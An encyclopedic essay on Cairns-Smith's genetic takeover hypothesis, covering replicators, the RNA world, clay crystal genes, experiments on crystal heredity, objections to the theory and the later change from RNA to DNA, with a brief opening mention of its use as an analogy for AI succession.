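# Genetic takeover by a new replicator as a model of AI succession

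## Replicators and the puzzle of where DNA came from

Genetic takeover is the replacement of one genetic material by another within a continuous line of descent. The chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith introduced the term for a conjecture about the origin of life, which he set out for general readers in *Seven clues to the origin of life* (1985). He proposed that the first organisms carried their heredity in something much simpler than DNA (he favoured mineral crystals), and that nucleic acids, the chemical family that includes DNA, arose inside those organisms and later displaced the original material. Writers including the roboticist Hans Moravec and the biologist Richard Dawkins have since used genetic takeover as a model for AI succession, the replacement of humans by AI systems as the beings that run and continue civilization. If early organisms produced a new hereditary material that displaced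 their original one, the way it happened may help in judging whether machines that people build could displace people.

The model's value depends on the biology behind it, which begins with the puzzle that DNA looks far too complicated to have been the first replicator. Stating this puzzle properly requires four terms.

A replicator is anything that is copied and whose features affect how often it is copied. A chain letter is a replicator, because a version with a threat of bad luck for anyone who breaks the chain will probably be copied by more people than a version with a polite request. An office memo is not a replicator if a clerk makes one copy per employee regardless of what it says.

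Genetic material is the substance that holds an organism's heritable information. In a tomato plant it is DNA, and a gardener who saves seed from a cherry tomato relies on that DNA to get cherry tomatoes the next summer. The stem, leaves and small red fruit are the plant's phenotype, which is the body, machinery and effects that a replicator brings about.

Fidelity is the accuracy with which information passes from one generation of copies to the next. A photocopy of a photocopy of a photocopy goes grey because the fidelity is poor. If each unit of a message is copied correctly with probability q, and errors are independent, a message of L units is copied without error with probability q^L. At 99% accuracy per unit, this happens about 37% of the time for a message of 100 units, and about once in 23,000 attempts for a message of 1,000 units. Long messages therefore need accurate copying machinery,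 and in living things, specifying that machinery takes long messages.

Things evolve by natural selection if they reproduce and vary, if their offspring inherit some of that variation, and if some of the inherited differences affect how well they survive and reproduce. Cairns-Smith gives a slightly longer list of "ifs", which includes competition, and points out that none of them requires the things to be alive. He calls anything that takes part in evolution an organism, even if nobody would call it living. On this view, explaining the origin of life means first explaining the origin of evolution, which requires finding something that meets these conditions and is simple enough to arise unaided.

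### Why DNA and proteins form a circle

All known organisms use the same central system. DNA is a long chain of nucleotides, small units that each carry one of four bases, or chemical "letters" (A, T, G or C). A pairs with T and G pairs with C, so either strand of the double helix specifies the other. To use a stretch of DNA, a cell first copies it into RNA, a close chemical relative. A ribosome, a large molecular machine made of RNA and protein, then moves along the RNA three letters at a time. At each step, loose adaptor molecules, each carrying an amino acid, bump into the open slot at random until one with the matching three letters fits. The ribosome adds that amino acid to a growing chain and moves on. The finished chain folds into a protein, and the order of the amino acids determines its shape.

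Many of these proteins are enzymes, catalysts that speed up particular reactions. Enzymes copy the DNA, make the RNA, load the adaptors, and produce the nucleotides and many of the amino acids that the system uses. DNA therefore cannot replicate without the help of proteins (Shapiro 2007), but a cell cannot make those proteins without DNA to specify them.

Cairns-Smith thinks the system could not have started as a cruder version of itself, because a clumsy enzyme is worse than none. It transforms the wrong molecules, including parts of the machinery that makes enzymes, so the next batch of enzymes is even worse. The chemist Leslie Orgel (2004), in *Prebiotic Chemistry and the Origin of the RNA World*, also argues that even a system with only two letters and a handful of amino acids would be too complicated to have assembled itself from nonliving chemistry. An interlocked system like this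 must be a product of evolution, which means that something with simpler needs was already evolving before the system's parts came to depend on one another.

### The RNA world

In the late 1960s Carl Woese, Francis Crick and Orgel each asked whether nucleic acids (the family of molecules that includes DNA and RNA) or proteins could have worked without the other. Base pairing gives a nucleic acid an obvious way to direct its own copying, and nobody knew of a comparable mechanism for proteins. Nucleic acids therefore seemed the better candidate, provided they could also do the work that enzymes do now. Their ability to do so was a guess until the early 1980s, when the laboratories of Thomas Cech and Sidney Altman discovered ribozymes, RNA molecules that act as catalysts.

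The RNA world hypothesis, which Walter Gilbert named in 1986, holds that RNA served as both genetic material and catalyst before genetically encoded proteins existed. If one kind of molecule did both jobs, neither DNA nor encoded proteins had to come first, and natural selection can explain both as later improvements.

The best evidence is the ribosome. Researchers found from its structure that the part that joins amino acids is RNA, so the machine that makes all of life's coded proteins is itself a ribozyme. Orgel calls this the smoking gun. Chemical leftovers are further evidence. For example, ATP, which cells use to transfer phosphate groups, carries the base adenine, which has no evident use in that job but is what RNA needs for pairing. In *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?*, the physicist Paul Higgs (2026) grades each step of the argument. He gives his top mark, "very strong",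 to the claim that RNA replication preceded coded proteins and to the claim that RNA worked as gene and catalyst together.

Copying used to be the awkward gap. No known organism contains a ribozyme that copies RNA in general, so researchers have had to evolve such molecules in the laboratory. For two decades, the successful ones were 150 to 300 nucleotides long and could not make copies of themselves or their complementary strands. In *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026) started from about 12 trillion short random sequences and selected those that could join building blocks along a template. After 18 rounds of selection and some trimming, they had QT45, a ribozyme only 45 nucleotides long. In partly frozen water, where dissolved molecules become concentrated in the remaining liquid, QT45 made its complementary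 strand with 94.1% fidelity per nucleotide. In separate reactions, it made a copy of itself from the complementary strand.

This is a remarkable result, but still some way from a replicator that could keep itself going. Yields were about 0.2% after 72 days. QT45 has a half-life of about 117 days, so roughly a third of it would break down over the same period, far more than copying at that rate could replace. About one in nine of the full-length complementary strands was free of errors. The two halves of the cycle also interfere with each other, because a finished strand tends to stick to its template and block further copying. Gianni and colleagues also supplied raw material that nobody was there to prepare on the early Earth: ready-made triplets of nucleotides, chemically primed to react, for the complementary strand, and a defined set of building blocks, instead of a random mixture, for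 the copy of QT45 itself.

### The supply of nucleotides

A nucleotide consists of a base, a sugar (ribose, in RNA) and a phosphate group. The classic way to make ribose without living things is the formose reaction, which turns formaldehyde into a mixture of many sugars. Only a little of the mixture is ribose, and the same conditions soon destroy the sugars. Adenine, one of the bases, forms from hydrogen cyanide, but only when the cyanide is far more concentrated than it would have been in an open ocean. The base and the phosphate must then each attach to the ribose at the right point. Ordinary chemistry also makes both left-handed and right-handed nucleotides, and the wrong form interferes with copying. Orgel reviewed these problems in 2004 and found no convincing route from simple starting materials to any complete nucleotide, with the joining of base to ribose the weakest step.

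Cairns-Smith had earlier estimated the odds of making a primed nucleotide by chance. He counted 14 major hurdles and allowed ten small operations for each, such as a mixing, a drying or a pouring-off, which makes 140 operations in the right order. If the right thing happens by luck one time in six at each operation, the odds are the same as those of throwing 140 sixes in a row, one in 6^140, or about one in 10^109. One throw per second since the Earth formed would allow only about 10^15 runs of 140 throws.

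He then changes one rule so that the player may keep each six and go on to the next. Getting 140 sixes now takes about 140 × 6 seconds, or 14 minutes. The difference comes from a memory of past success, which heredity also provides. The calculation is meant to show that chance alone could not achieve long, orderly manufacture, but that organisms that already evolve could easily manage it.

The figure of 10^109 should not be taken too seriously. The one-in-six odds and the ten operations per hurdle are guesses, though Cairns-Smith thought them generous, and the calculation assumes essentially one fixed sequence of steps, each with an independent chance of success. Chemists have since challenged that assumption. John Sutherland's group found a way to build some nucleotides without first making free ribose and free bases, which avoids Orgel's weakest link. Direct assembly no longer looks hopeless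 either. *Possible Enantioseparation of Racemic Ribose on Chiral Surface Formed by Adsorption of Nucleobases* (2025) reviews successes that include bases joining to ribose in tiny water droplets, and *The Role of Pyrophosphate in the Origin of Life* (2026) draws on an experiment in which adenine, ribose and phosphate formed a complete RNA nucleotide in one pot, on silica. Vázquez-Salazar (2026), in *Complex and Messy Prebiotic Chemistry*, argues that a chemically messy environment may even have helped. Borate minerals stabilize ribose, ultraviolet light destroys some by-products faster than it destroys the useful molecules, and several routes can lead to the same intermediate.

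Researchers now know of ways nucleotides could form without life, but in 2025 and 2026 they still disagree about how much would have formed and how pure it would have been. *Who Decides What Is Prebiotically Plausible?* (2025) makes the basic objection that a chemist who uses pure, concentrated reagents and changes the conditions at the right moments can make almost any compound, so success in the laboratory is weak evidence about what would happen in a pond. Kahana (2026) presses this objection hardest in *The RNA-First Fallacy*. He accepts that RNA is very ancient but not that it was therefore the first system to evolve. In his view, the published routes either steer the chemistry towards a product chosen in advance or produce a mixture of many compounds, and he thinks that networks of simpler molecules that help to make one another must have come earlier. Higgs, who defends RNA as the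 first genetic material, rates the supply of RNA as "strong", his second-highest grade. He concedes that nobody has much idea what concentrations were reached on the early Earth, and that he is not an organic chemist.

The nucleotides must then link into chains, and *Amino acids catalyse RNA formation under ambient alkaline conditions* (2025) still treats the formation of RNA long enough to start copying itself as an open question. The gap in length, at least, has since narrowed. Orgel describes experiments in which montmorillonite, a common clay, helped nucleotides link into chains of up to 40, and QT45 is only 45 nucleotides long. But the nucleotides in those experiments carried an artificial activating group that was probably not available on the early Earth.

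All of this makes the argument from supply weaker than it was in 1985, but it still has some force. Cairns-Smith concluded from it that only natural selection could have set up a reliable nucleotide factory, so earlier organisms must have lived without nucleotides and evolved the ability to make them. He found a second hint in metabolism. Cells build their components outwards from about a dozen small central molecules. Some amino acids are a short step from this centre, while a DNA nucleotide is about 18 enzyme-driven steps away. Nucleotides would therefore have come late if biochemistry grew outwards from the centre.

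That hint is not strong. The pathway could have grown backwards, as organisms used up a natural stock of nucleotides and evolved ways to make them from ever simpler ingredients. Cairns-Smith doubts this because many of the intermediates are unstable. Orgel has a more general reason for caution. If an RNA world came before protein enzymes, the reactions that enzymes now carry out reveal little about the chemistry before the RNA world.

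Higgs rejects the idea of any genetic polymer before RNA. A ribozyme works because of its folded shape, and the same sequence on a different chemical backbone would fold differently, so a lineage that changed its polymer would lose its working ribozymes even if it kept their sequences. This is a good argument against a predecessor whose sequences passed directly into RNA. It has much less force if the predecessor was chemically unrelated to RNA and the first nucleic acids served some other function in the organisms that made them. Orgel took this possibility seriously, though he admitted that it had its own problems. It is therefore still worth asking, as Cairns-Smith did because nucleotides are so hard to make, whether a simpler replicator could have come first and then vanished.

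## How clay crystals could have given way to nucleic acids

Cairns-Smith's answer combines two separate claims. The first is that a line of organisms can exchange its genetic material for another without ever ceasing to reproduce. The second is that DNA and RNA replaced clay as the genetic material. He published the idea in 1966, in *The origin of life and the nature of the primitive gene*, developed it at length in *Genetic Takeover* (1982), and retold it in *Seven clues to the origin of life*. In a later article, *Sketches for a Mineral Genetic Material*, he still argued that natural selection on inorganic materials drove the change from geochemistry to biochemistry. The first claim does not depend on clay, and he explains it with the analogies of an arch and a rope.

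### The arch and the rope

A builder can make a stone arch one stone at a time by first putting up a solid wall and then removing the stones beneath the curve. Someone who never saw the wall might wonder how the arch was built, since each stone leans on its neighbours and half an arch would fall down.

Cairns-Smith compares the chemistry of the cell to an arch in which each stone leans on many others. Aspartic acid, for example, is one of the 20 amino acids in proteins. Nearly every enzyme contains some, so nearly every reaction in the cell depends on it, including the reactions that make aspartic acid. Cells also use it to build some of the bases in DNA and RNA. It is hard to see how any part of such a system could have come first, unless something that has since disappeared did the work the other parts do now. Cairns-Smith calls this earlier support scaffolding.

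This is a good argument for earlier and simpler machinery, but it leaves open what that machinery was made of. In an RNA world, the scaffolding for proteins would have been RNA that worked as both gene and catalyst. To argue that the earlier machinery was made of something else, Cairns-Smith turns to the history of technology. A primitive ("low-tech") device has to work almost immediately, so people make it from whatever is at hand, whereas an advanced ("high-tech") device only has to work once it is complete, so its designer can choose specialised parts that would be useless alone. This is why a calculator isn't made of the same materials as an abacus. The first organisms had to be low-tech, so Cairns-Smith suspects that they consisted of quite different materials from modern ones. The comparison makes a change of material plausible but doesn't show that one was necessary.

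If the genetic material did change, the line of descent had to survive the change, as a rope can survive a change of fibre. No single fibre has to run the length of the rope, because the fibres overlap and grip one another. A ropemaker could start with hemp, feed in more and more sisal as the hemp ran out, and finish with pure sisal, and the rope would still hold. Organisms likewise pass on a bundle of genes, and over many generations a lineage gains some genes and loses others. Natural selection does not require all the genes to be made of the same substance or to act in the same way. Together they only have to produce a phenotype that helps them all persist. A lineage could therefore begin with genes of one material, have genes of both for a long period, and end with genes of the other.

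Cairns-Smith calls the process "a gradual takeover" when he introduces the rope, and his glossary also describes it as gradual. No organism swaps all its genes at once, and no hemp fibre in the rope turns into a sisal fibre.

### How a crystal could store and copy information

The first gene had no machinery to help it. Cairns-Smith uses the term "naked gene" for an organism made only of genetic material. Its surroundings would have to supply units for building copies, conditions in which those units fall into place, and some reason for certain genes to do better than others. He considers organic molecules poor candidates because they assemble themselves properly only when they are fairly large, and something has to make the large molecules first. Crystals, by contrast, assemble themselves from small units that ordinary geology provides.

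Clay crystals grow from a supersaturated solution, which contains more dissolved material than it can hold indefinitely. Units constantly attach to the surface of a growing crystal and come loose again. A unit in the wrong position is held less firmly and usually comes off before others bury it. This error correction fails if the solution is too supersaturated, because new units then bury misplaced ones before they can leave. A very supersaturated solution also starts new crystals that have no parent and so inherit nothing. A crystal gene therefore needs a solution that stays only slightly supersaturated.

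Cairns-Smith describes an experiment that shows why crystal growth is difficult to sustain. A solution of 250 grams of photographer's "hypo" (sodium thiosulphate) in 75 millilitres of hot water cools under a lid, and then one tiny crystal is dropped in. The crystal grows visibly and breaks, and the pieces grow in turn until they crowd the beaker. The process stops after a few minutes because the crystals have used up the excess dissolved hypo. Keeping it going for a million years would take a steady inflow of fresh solution and an outflow to carry crystals away.

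The Earth provides both for clay. Water slowly dissolves hard rocks such as granite and seeps through porous ground, where clay crystals too small to see grow out of it. Kloprogge and Hartman (2022) write in *Clays and the Origin of Life* that clays make up about half of all sedimentary rock, and that people have long compared crystals with organisms. Cairns-Smith made the comparison specific enough to say which crystals might have been genes.

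A crystal gene is a mineral crystal that stores information in its irregularities, which crystallographers call defects, and copies their pattern as it grows and breaks. A perfectly regular crystal would store no information, just as a page filled with "abcabcabc" carries no message, but real crystals always have defects. Cairns-Smith describes two designs for a crystal gene.

The information could lie in the order of the layers in a stack. Clay crystals consist of thin sheets, and in clays of the mica type one sheet can rest on another in six different ways. To copy the sequence, the crystal has to grow only at its edges, which widens every sheet without changing the order. It then has to break straight through the stack, so that every fragment has the complete sequence. Cairns-Smith compares this to a book whose pages keep getting bigger until a guillotine cuts it into several smaller books.

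He calculates that a stack of 140 sheets could hold as much information as a record of 140 throws of a die, the number of throws he had used to show how unlikely it was for nucleotides to form by chance. About 36 sheets would have as many possible arrangements as a strand of 45 nucleotides, the length of the ribozyme QT45. But real crystals that seem to grow this way are much thinner. Crystals of illite, a common clay in undersea sandstones, often have only three or four sheets, and four sheets allow at most 6 × 6 × 6, or 216, arrangements.

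Alternatively, the information could be a pattern on the face of each sheet. Sheets of kaolinite, the main mineral in china clay, have a slight asymmetry that can point in any of three directions, and a single sheet is a patchwork of areas that point different ways. To copy this pattern, the crystal has to grow by adding sheets on top, each repeating the patchwork beneath it, and it has to break between sheets. Because every sheet has the same pattern, both pieces carry it wherever the break comes. Some kaolinite crystals look as if they grow this way. Under the electron microscope they appear as columns with complicated grooves down their sides, and the outline of the cross-section seems to persist over many thousands of sheets. X-ray studies also show that the direction in one part of a sheet tends to continue in the sheets above and below.

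If crystal growth corrects errors, why does it not also correct the irregularities that hold the information in both designs? Cairns-Smith replies that an irregularity can be easier to repeat than to remove. Suppose that a square patch of a sheet, 100 units across, points the "wrong" way. A new sheet that corrected the patch would fit better along its border, which is about 400 units long, but worse over the 10,000 units beneath. The new sheet will therefore probably repeat the patch. The numbers are only an illustration, but area grows faster than perimeter, so large patches should copy more faithfully than small ones. Using large patches reduces how much information a sheet can hold, but Cairns-Smith's advice for a primitive gene is still to "write big".

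### Selection in a piece of sandstone

Copying a pattern leads to evolution only if the pattern affects how well the crystal survives or spreads. Cairns-Smith gives the example of a porous sandstone with a slightly supersaturated solution seeping through it. Two crystal genes start to grow in different parts of the stone, and each produces thousands of crystals with a characteristic shape. In one part, the crystals clog the pores, so the solution flows elsewhere and the crystals stop growing. In the other, the crystals are spindly and leave channels open, so the solution keeps flowing and they gradually fill the stone. Fragments break off, wash into other sandstones and start growing there.

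Occasional copying mistakes keep some variety in the population. Crystals that clog the stone always disappear from the population, as do crystals so small that the current carries them away. Cairns-Smith expects a region to end up with one general style of crystal, or a few if the rocks and flow rates varied. He adds that water sometimes rushes through the stone before it has dissolved much rock, and that this weaker solution starts to dissolve the clay. Crystals with thin, flexible strands that fluff up into a tangle in fast water would slow the flow around them and survive.

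He offers these only as plausible stories, but they have counterparts in real rocks. Illite grows in marine sandstones as thin, seaweed-like strands that alter the flow of fluids, and it is a nuisance to oil companies because it clogs the rock. In an interview for *Life's Crystal Code*, Cairns-Smith named chlorite as a favourite candidate because it often coats the grains of a sandstone without blocking the flow between them. A clay crystal's shape can clearly affect how well it keeps growing, but it is doubtful whether its fragments inherit that shape.

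If they do, a crystal gene can also acquire a phenotype that extends beyond the crystal itself. One clay may affect how others form by changing the water's acidity or flow, or by giving new crystals a surface to start on. A gene clay might thus cause a second clay to grow around it as a glue or protective packing. If the packing dissolved and regrew faster than the genes, it would shield them by evening out changes in the solution.

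Richard Dawkins took the idea further in *The Blind Watchmaker*, in what he called one of his little flights of fancy. He imagined a clay that happens to dam streams. More of the same clay settles in the still pools behind the dams, the pools dry out in the dry season, and the wind carries the dust to other streams. Tim Tyler reproduces the passage in *A. G. Cairns-Smith*, a collection of comments on the theory.

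### From clay to nucleic acids in five stages

Cairns-Smith tells the rest of the story in five stages, "simply as a mental exercise, without any assertion that the details are true". The old system makes the new material, which then starts being copied, carries useful hereditary information, takes over the old system's functions one by one, and finally runs without the old system.

Clay organisms would have needed a source of carbon before they could make organic molecules, and Cairns-Smith thinks they took it from carbon dioxide with the help of sunlight. Some minerals can use light to drive similar reactions on their own, though the yields are small. Under ultraviolet light, iron salts dissolved in water turn carbon dioxide into small molecules such as formic acid. In sunlight, damp crystals of titanium dioxide containing some iron turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Ultraviolet light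 also breaks up the molecules it helps to make, but natural selection among clay organisms could have improved the process. Clay is suited to it because it often contains iron atoms, which absorb light, and its extremely thin sheets could keep apart the electric charges that light separates.

Making something as complicated as a nucleotide would have taken a long series of steps in the right order. A modern bacterium manages this with enzymes that recognise the right molecule wherever it is. Cairns-Smith thinks the clay organisms worked more like an automatic factory with a single product, in which the layout of flasks, tubes and pumps fixes the order of operations. The parts at least are realistic, since many clays form tubes and vessels without genetic control, and many hold on to organic molecules. It is much less clear how genes in a crystal could have specified the layout. He suggests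 that patterned sheets might crumple in particular ways, as a protein chain does, and hopes that laboratory work on crystal genes will one day allow a more definite answer.

Such a factory would have evolved only if its products helped the clay, and he finds possible uses for nearly all of them. Oxalic acid keeps aluminium in solution, which helps clay to form. Formic acid could have kept the water's acidity steady. Amino acids bind metals, whose concentrations affect how clays crystallise. Polysaccharides, which are long chains of sugars, form slimes and jellies that could have kept a colony in the light without letting it dry out or wash away. The bases in nucleotides slip easily between sheets of clay, and the string of phosphates on a primed nucleotide sticks to the edges of the sheets. Molecules like nucleotides might therefore have first served to hold clay crystals together.

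He guesses that RNA-like chains, too, first had a use unrelated to heredity, as a building material for organisms. Matching stretches of chain lock together, so the chains can fold up or join to make complicated objects. The same matching also lets a chain line up the units for a new chain. An organism that made these molecules for structure would already have had a possible template and a supply of units, so copying could have begun by accident.

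Traits often gain a second use in this way as organisms evolve. Cats now wash with tongues that first evolved for other uses, and a furry coat perhaps keeps an animal warm only if the animal can keep it clean. The analogy supports the general pattern better than it supports the chemistry. Experiments with ribozymes show that RNA is hard to copy without protein enzymes, even when chemists prepare the ingredients, and Cairns-Smith does not explain how a clay organism would have separated a finished copy from its template.

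An organism might at first copy a chain equally often whatever its sequence. The chain becomes a useful gene when differences in its sequence affect the organism, for instance because the sequence determines how the chain folds into a tool or how firmly several chains lock together. Organisms with a better sequence then leave more descendants, which inherit both the clay genes and the improved chain. In his summary in *Genetic Takeover*, Cairns-Smith places organisms with both inorganic and organic genes before the point at which nucleic acid took complete control.

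The theory includes no mechanism for translating a sequence of clay sheets into a sequence of bases, and it does not need one. Tyler explains why in an essay also called *Genetic Takeover*. If the new genetic material arises as a product of the old organism, it can begin with no information. The organism does not yet depend on it, so it can vary without fatal results. The new genetic machinery therefore does not have to read the old genes to keep the line of descent from breaking, as had seemed necessary. That requirement would have limited the first genetic material to something related to DNA.

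Suppose some clay genes produce a mineral layer that traps a harmful metal. Later an RNA-like chain happens to bind the same metal, and selection improves it until the layer is no longer needed. The organism still gets rid of the metal, but it uses new instructions, and nobody could work out the old ones by studying them. Tyler thinks that a good deal of information can still pass indirectly from the old genes to the new ones. The old genes create the environment in which the new ones evolve, and each new component probably does a job related to its predecessor's. This is quite different from a replacement in which organisms copy their existing sequences into a new substance.

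On Cairns-Smith's account, RNA-like molecules somehow came to help amino acids join into chains, and the genetic code and the machinery for making proteins grew out of this. He says this must have been a long, gradual process, and thinks it was possible only inside organisms that were already working and evolving. Protein enzymes and new kinds of membrane then took over from what he calls the "clumsy clay apparatus". Organisms still needed clay until nucleic acids and proteins could together perform every essential function, including making more of themselves.

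Cairns-Smith argues that nucleic acids and proteins replaced clay crystals because organic molecules make better machinery. In a competition over the control of molecules, he writes, "the system with the smallest fingers will win". A crystal that assembles easily from a solution also dissolves easily, and the smallest pieces are the most likely to fall apart. The atoms in organic molecules are much harder to arrange, but once joined they stay joined. Organic machinery can therefore be far smaller, down to sockets that bind only one kind of molecule.

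The early steps happened for different reasons than the final takeover by nucleic acids. The first organic molecules spread because they helped clay organisms survive and make more clay. None of the early steps required an organism to benefit from losing its clay genes. Selection favoured each addition for its immediate benefit, and together the additions made clay unnecessary.

The takeover need not have removed crystal genes from the rest of the world either. If they arose spontaneously once, they should be able to arise again, and modern organisms would have no reason to eat them. Cairns-Smith thinks it quite possible that very simple crystal genes are all around us, unrecognised.

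### Experiments on crystal heredity

This account depends on whether a crystal can pass on a pattern accurately. The most encouraging result for clay in Cairns-Smith's book comes from Armin Weiss of the University of Munich, who reported in 1981 that he had grown new sheets of smectite, a clay whose sheets water can push apart, between the sheets of existing crystals. The new sheets had a similar density of electric charge to the old ones, and the resemblance lasted for more than 20 generations.

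Cairns-Smith had good reason to welcome this result, but he was cautious about it. The conditions were highly contrived, and Weiss had not yet published the details. More importantly, a similar charge density shows only that the copy has about as much charge for its size as the original, not that the charges are in the same places. A lineage of crystals that inherited only their overall charge density would have some heredity, but far too little to specify a chemical factory.

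Bullard, Freudenthal and colleagues (2007), in *Test of Cairns-Smith's 'crystals-as-genes' hypothesis*, looked for inheritance of an actual pattern. They used potassium hydrogen phthalate instead of clay because it suits a well-defined test, though it has nothing to do with the early Earth. Their crystals were full of screw dislocations, which are lines around which the crystal's layers spiral. A small hill forms where a dislocation reaches the surface of a growing crystal. If the dislocations run parallel through the crystal, every slice should have them in the same places, like a stack of punched computer cards with identical holes.

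Bullard and colleagues located the hills with several kinds of microscope and used fractal analysis to measure how they were arranged. They then split "mother" crystals and let the pieces keep growing in a solution containing a fluorescent dye. The dye showed where hills were active in the "daughters", so the team could look for the mother's pattern there. They did not claim to have found a working gene, and they concluded that researchers need a molecular explanation of how dislocations start. This gap is serious because a dislocation that starts afresh in a daughter crystal is a copying error, and without knowing how often that happens, nobody can predict how much information such a crystal could pass on.

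The best evidence that crystals can copy a sequence comes from a material designed for the purpose. In *Robust self-replication of combinatorial information via crystal growth and scission*, Schulman, Yurke and Winfree (2012) made ribbon-shaped crystals out of DNA tiles, small units built from DNA that stick to particular other tiles. The DNA served as a construction material, and no enzyme copied it. The arrangement of the tiles encoded a sequence of four bits, which each new layer copied from the layer before. Mechanical force then broke the ribbons (scission), and each break created new ends where growth could continue.

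The crystals copied 99.98% of bits correctly, and each growing end produced roughly 40 copies of its sequence per generation. After two generations, 78% of the four-bit sequences were still correct. This figure is lower partly because an error in any of the four bits makes a sequence wrong, and each sequence is copied through many layers in two generations. Schulman and colleagues calculate that the process is accurate enough, in principle, to multiply a four-bit sequence 1,000-fold with half of the copies correct. The ribozyme QT45 copies each unit much less accurately, but it has to join its units with strong chemical bonds, while the tiles only have to stick together.

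This experiment supports the mechanism of growth and breakage that Cairns-Smith proposed. It also supports his claim that the mechanism has an advantage over DNA replication in cells, which must coordinate copying the DNA with separating its two strands. A ribbon needs no such coordination because all its layers carry the same sequence. In Caltech's account of the work, Erik Winfree says that Cairns-Smith's principles and mechanisms are sound, but that the team did not fully demonstrate the theory.

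The researchers supplied the tiles, which are much more elaborate than anything in a natural clay solution. The crystals also did nothing with their sequences except copy them, so natural selection had nothing to act on. Schulman and Winfree had pointed out earlier, in *Programmable Control of Nucleation for Algorithmic Self-Assembly* (2006), that such ribbons also inherit errors, including changes in width. They argued that the right selection pressures could in principle produce crystal patterns of any complexity.

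Later work has extended the experiment without bringing it much closer to clay. *Enzyme-Free Exponential Amplification via Growth and Scission of Crisscross Ribbons* (2023) used growth and breakage to multiply ribbons made of single DNA strands. One main focus of the paper is a problem Cairns-Smith had noticed in minerals, that crystals can form without a parent crystal and quickly use up the supply of units. *DNA and the origins of life in micaceous clay* (2022) describes related research by Ned Seeman and his collaborators, who introduced mutations into self-replicating structures of folded DNA to study molecular evolution.

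*Genesis* (Hazen, 2005) describes a more direct test that Cairns-Smith had in mind for clay. An experimenter would grow a batch of clay crystals, use a small sample to seed a second batch, use some of that to seed a third, and so on. If crystals inherit their patterns and some patterns reproduce faster than others, the fastest should gradually become the only ones left. Microbiologists can follow evolution through successive batches of bacteria by reading their DNA. But when Hazen was writing, no technique could determine the arrangement of elements in a single particle of clay, and the test would require thousands of such readings.

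### Objections to clay

In *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry reject the clay theory because nobody has convincingly demonstrated heredity in clay. Irregularities in a crystal are genes only if the crystal copies them. In the passage that Tyler's collection reproduces, Maynard Smith and Szathmáry do accept that clay crystals multiply, that defects can store information, and that a porous sandstone could conceivably favour some crystals over others. They can also imagine how RNA might have replaced clay in small steps, perhaps after serving at first to stabilize it.

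They also use the arch analogy against its author. A builder has to be able to put up scaffolding without the arch, and the scaffolding has to carry the weight of the stones. They see no strong evidence that clay meets either condition. Even if clay could evolve a little, it might never have become complex enough to make RNA. This doubt about complexity is harder to answer than the doubt about heredity. The DNA tiles show that a crystal can copy a sequence, so a better experiment might yet find a mineral that does the same. But nobody has made anything like a mineral whose defects control a long chemical synthesis.

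*Life's Crystal Code* notes that some scientists also discount the idea because modern life shows no sign of inorganic ancestry. But no sign should remain if no information passed from the old genes to the new ones and new parts replaced all the old parts. This also means that living things cannot provide evidence for the theory, so the case for clay has to come from laboratories and rocks.

Piette and Heddle (2020), in *A Peptide–Nucleic Acid Replicator Origin for Life*, find clay replicators unconvincing because the theory requires one substance to replace another completely, without a persuasive argument for how this could have happened. They prefer a first replicator in which RNA and short protein chains helped to make each other from the start, so that each kind of molecule could keep its role.

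Their paper raises a similar difficulty for the RNA world. An RNA molecule that could copy itself would not need proteins, so it is hard to see how proteins gradually took over the copying. Any theory in which one kind of molecule takes over the work of another has to explain why the new molecule was useful before it could do that work. Cairns-Smith's explanation is that nucleic acids were first useful as ties and building materials. This is reasonable, but no experiment has shown a clay that evolves to make organic molecules because they help it.

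In *The Fifth Miracle*, which Tyler also quotes, the physicist Paul Davies says that there is very little experimental evidence for the clay theory, but that the basic principle of genetic takeover is sound whatever the merits of clay. He seems right about the logic, because each step needs only things that evolution is known to do, such as finding a new use for an existing part or dropping a redundant one, and no step depends on the chemistry of clay. But a possible process may never have happened, and the clay theory still has no observed case of one genetic material displacing another.

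## From RNA to DNA, the best supported change of genetic material

Even if clay genes existed, living things would preserve no trace of them. The case for a later change, from RNA to DNA, is much stronger, because every cell still contains both and still makes one from the other. *The Role of Chemistry Across Disciplines From Humanities to Life Sciences* (2026) sets out the usual view that life passed from a world of RNA alone to one of RNA and proteins, and then to the present one of DNA, RNA and proteins. DNA took over the long-term storage of hereditary information, while RNA kept its other functions.

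### Two small chemical changes

RNA and DNA are both chains of alternating sugars and phosphates, with a base attached to each sugar. The sugar in RNA, ribose, has a hydroxyl group (an oxygen and a hydrogen atom) at a position where the sugar in DNA, deoxyribose, has only a hydrogen atom. RNA also uses the base uracil where DNA uses thymine, which is uracil with a methyl group (one carbon and three hydrogen atoms) attached. Uracil and thymine both pair with adenine, so base pairing allows a sequence to be copied from RNA to DNA or back.

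RNA is fragile because the hydroxyl group sits beside the link to the next nucleotide and can react with that link, which cuts the chain. Metal ions, which most ribozymes need to work, speed up the reaction. DNA has no hydroxyl group at that position, so its chain lasts far longer.

DNA's use of thymine in place of uracil helps preserve its sequence. Cytosine (C) occasionally reacts with water and turns into uracil. In RNA, no enzyme could tell this new uracil from the uracil that belongs there. In DNA, which normally contains no uracil, repair enzymes can cut it out and use the opposite strand to restore the cytosine. DNA loses some of its bases more easily than RNA, but Samanta and Joyce (2017), in *A reverse transcriptase ribozyme*, judge that DNA's tougher backbone far outweighs this weakness.

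An organism with RNA genes would have needed several enzymes to switch to DNA. Ribonucleotide reductase turns the building blocks of RNA into those of DNA by removing the oxygen. Reverse transcriptase copies an RNA sequence into DNA, and DNA polymerase copies DNA from DNA, so the organism no longer needs an RNA original. An RNA polymerase that accepts DNA as a template then copies the stored sequences back into working RNA. Thymine requires one more enzyme, thymidylate synthase, which adds the methyl group.

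### What cells and viruses show about the order of events

Modern cells make RNA building blocks first, convert them into DNA building blocks, and make the thymine version of these from the uracil version. This order fits a history in which RNA came first, then DNA with uracil, and finally DNA with thymine. It is only a hint, since pathways can also evolve by gaining new steps at the start, but other evidence supports the same history. Cells start new strands of DNA with a short stretch of RNA. Their RNA polymerases normally copy DNA into RNA but can still copy RNA, and some infectious RNAs, such as the hepatitis delta virus, depend on this.

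Some viruses have genomes that resemble the proposed intermediate stages. Retroviruses such as HIV carry their genes as RNA and copy them into DNA inside the host cell. *Viruses and cells intertwined since the dawn of evolution* describes several viruses that infect bacteria and have uracil instead of thymine in their DNA. These viruses show that such genomes work, but they could have acquired them later rather than inheriting them from the time of the change.

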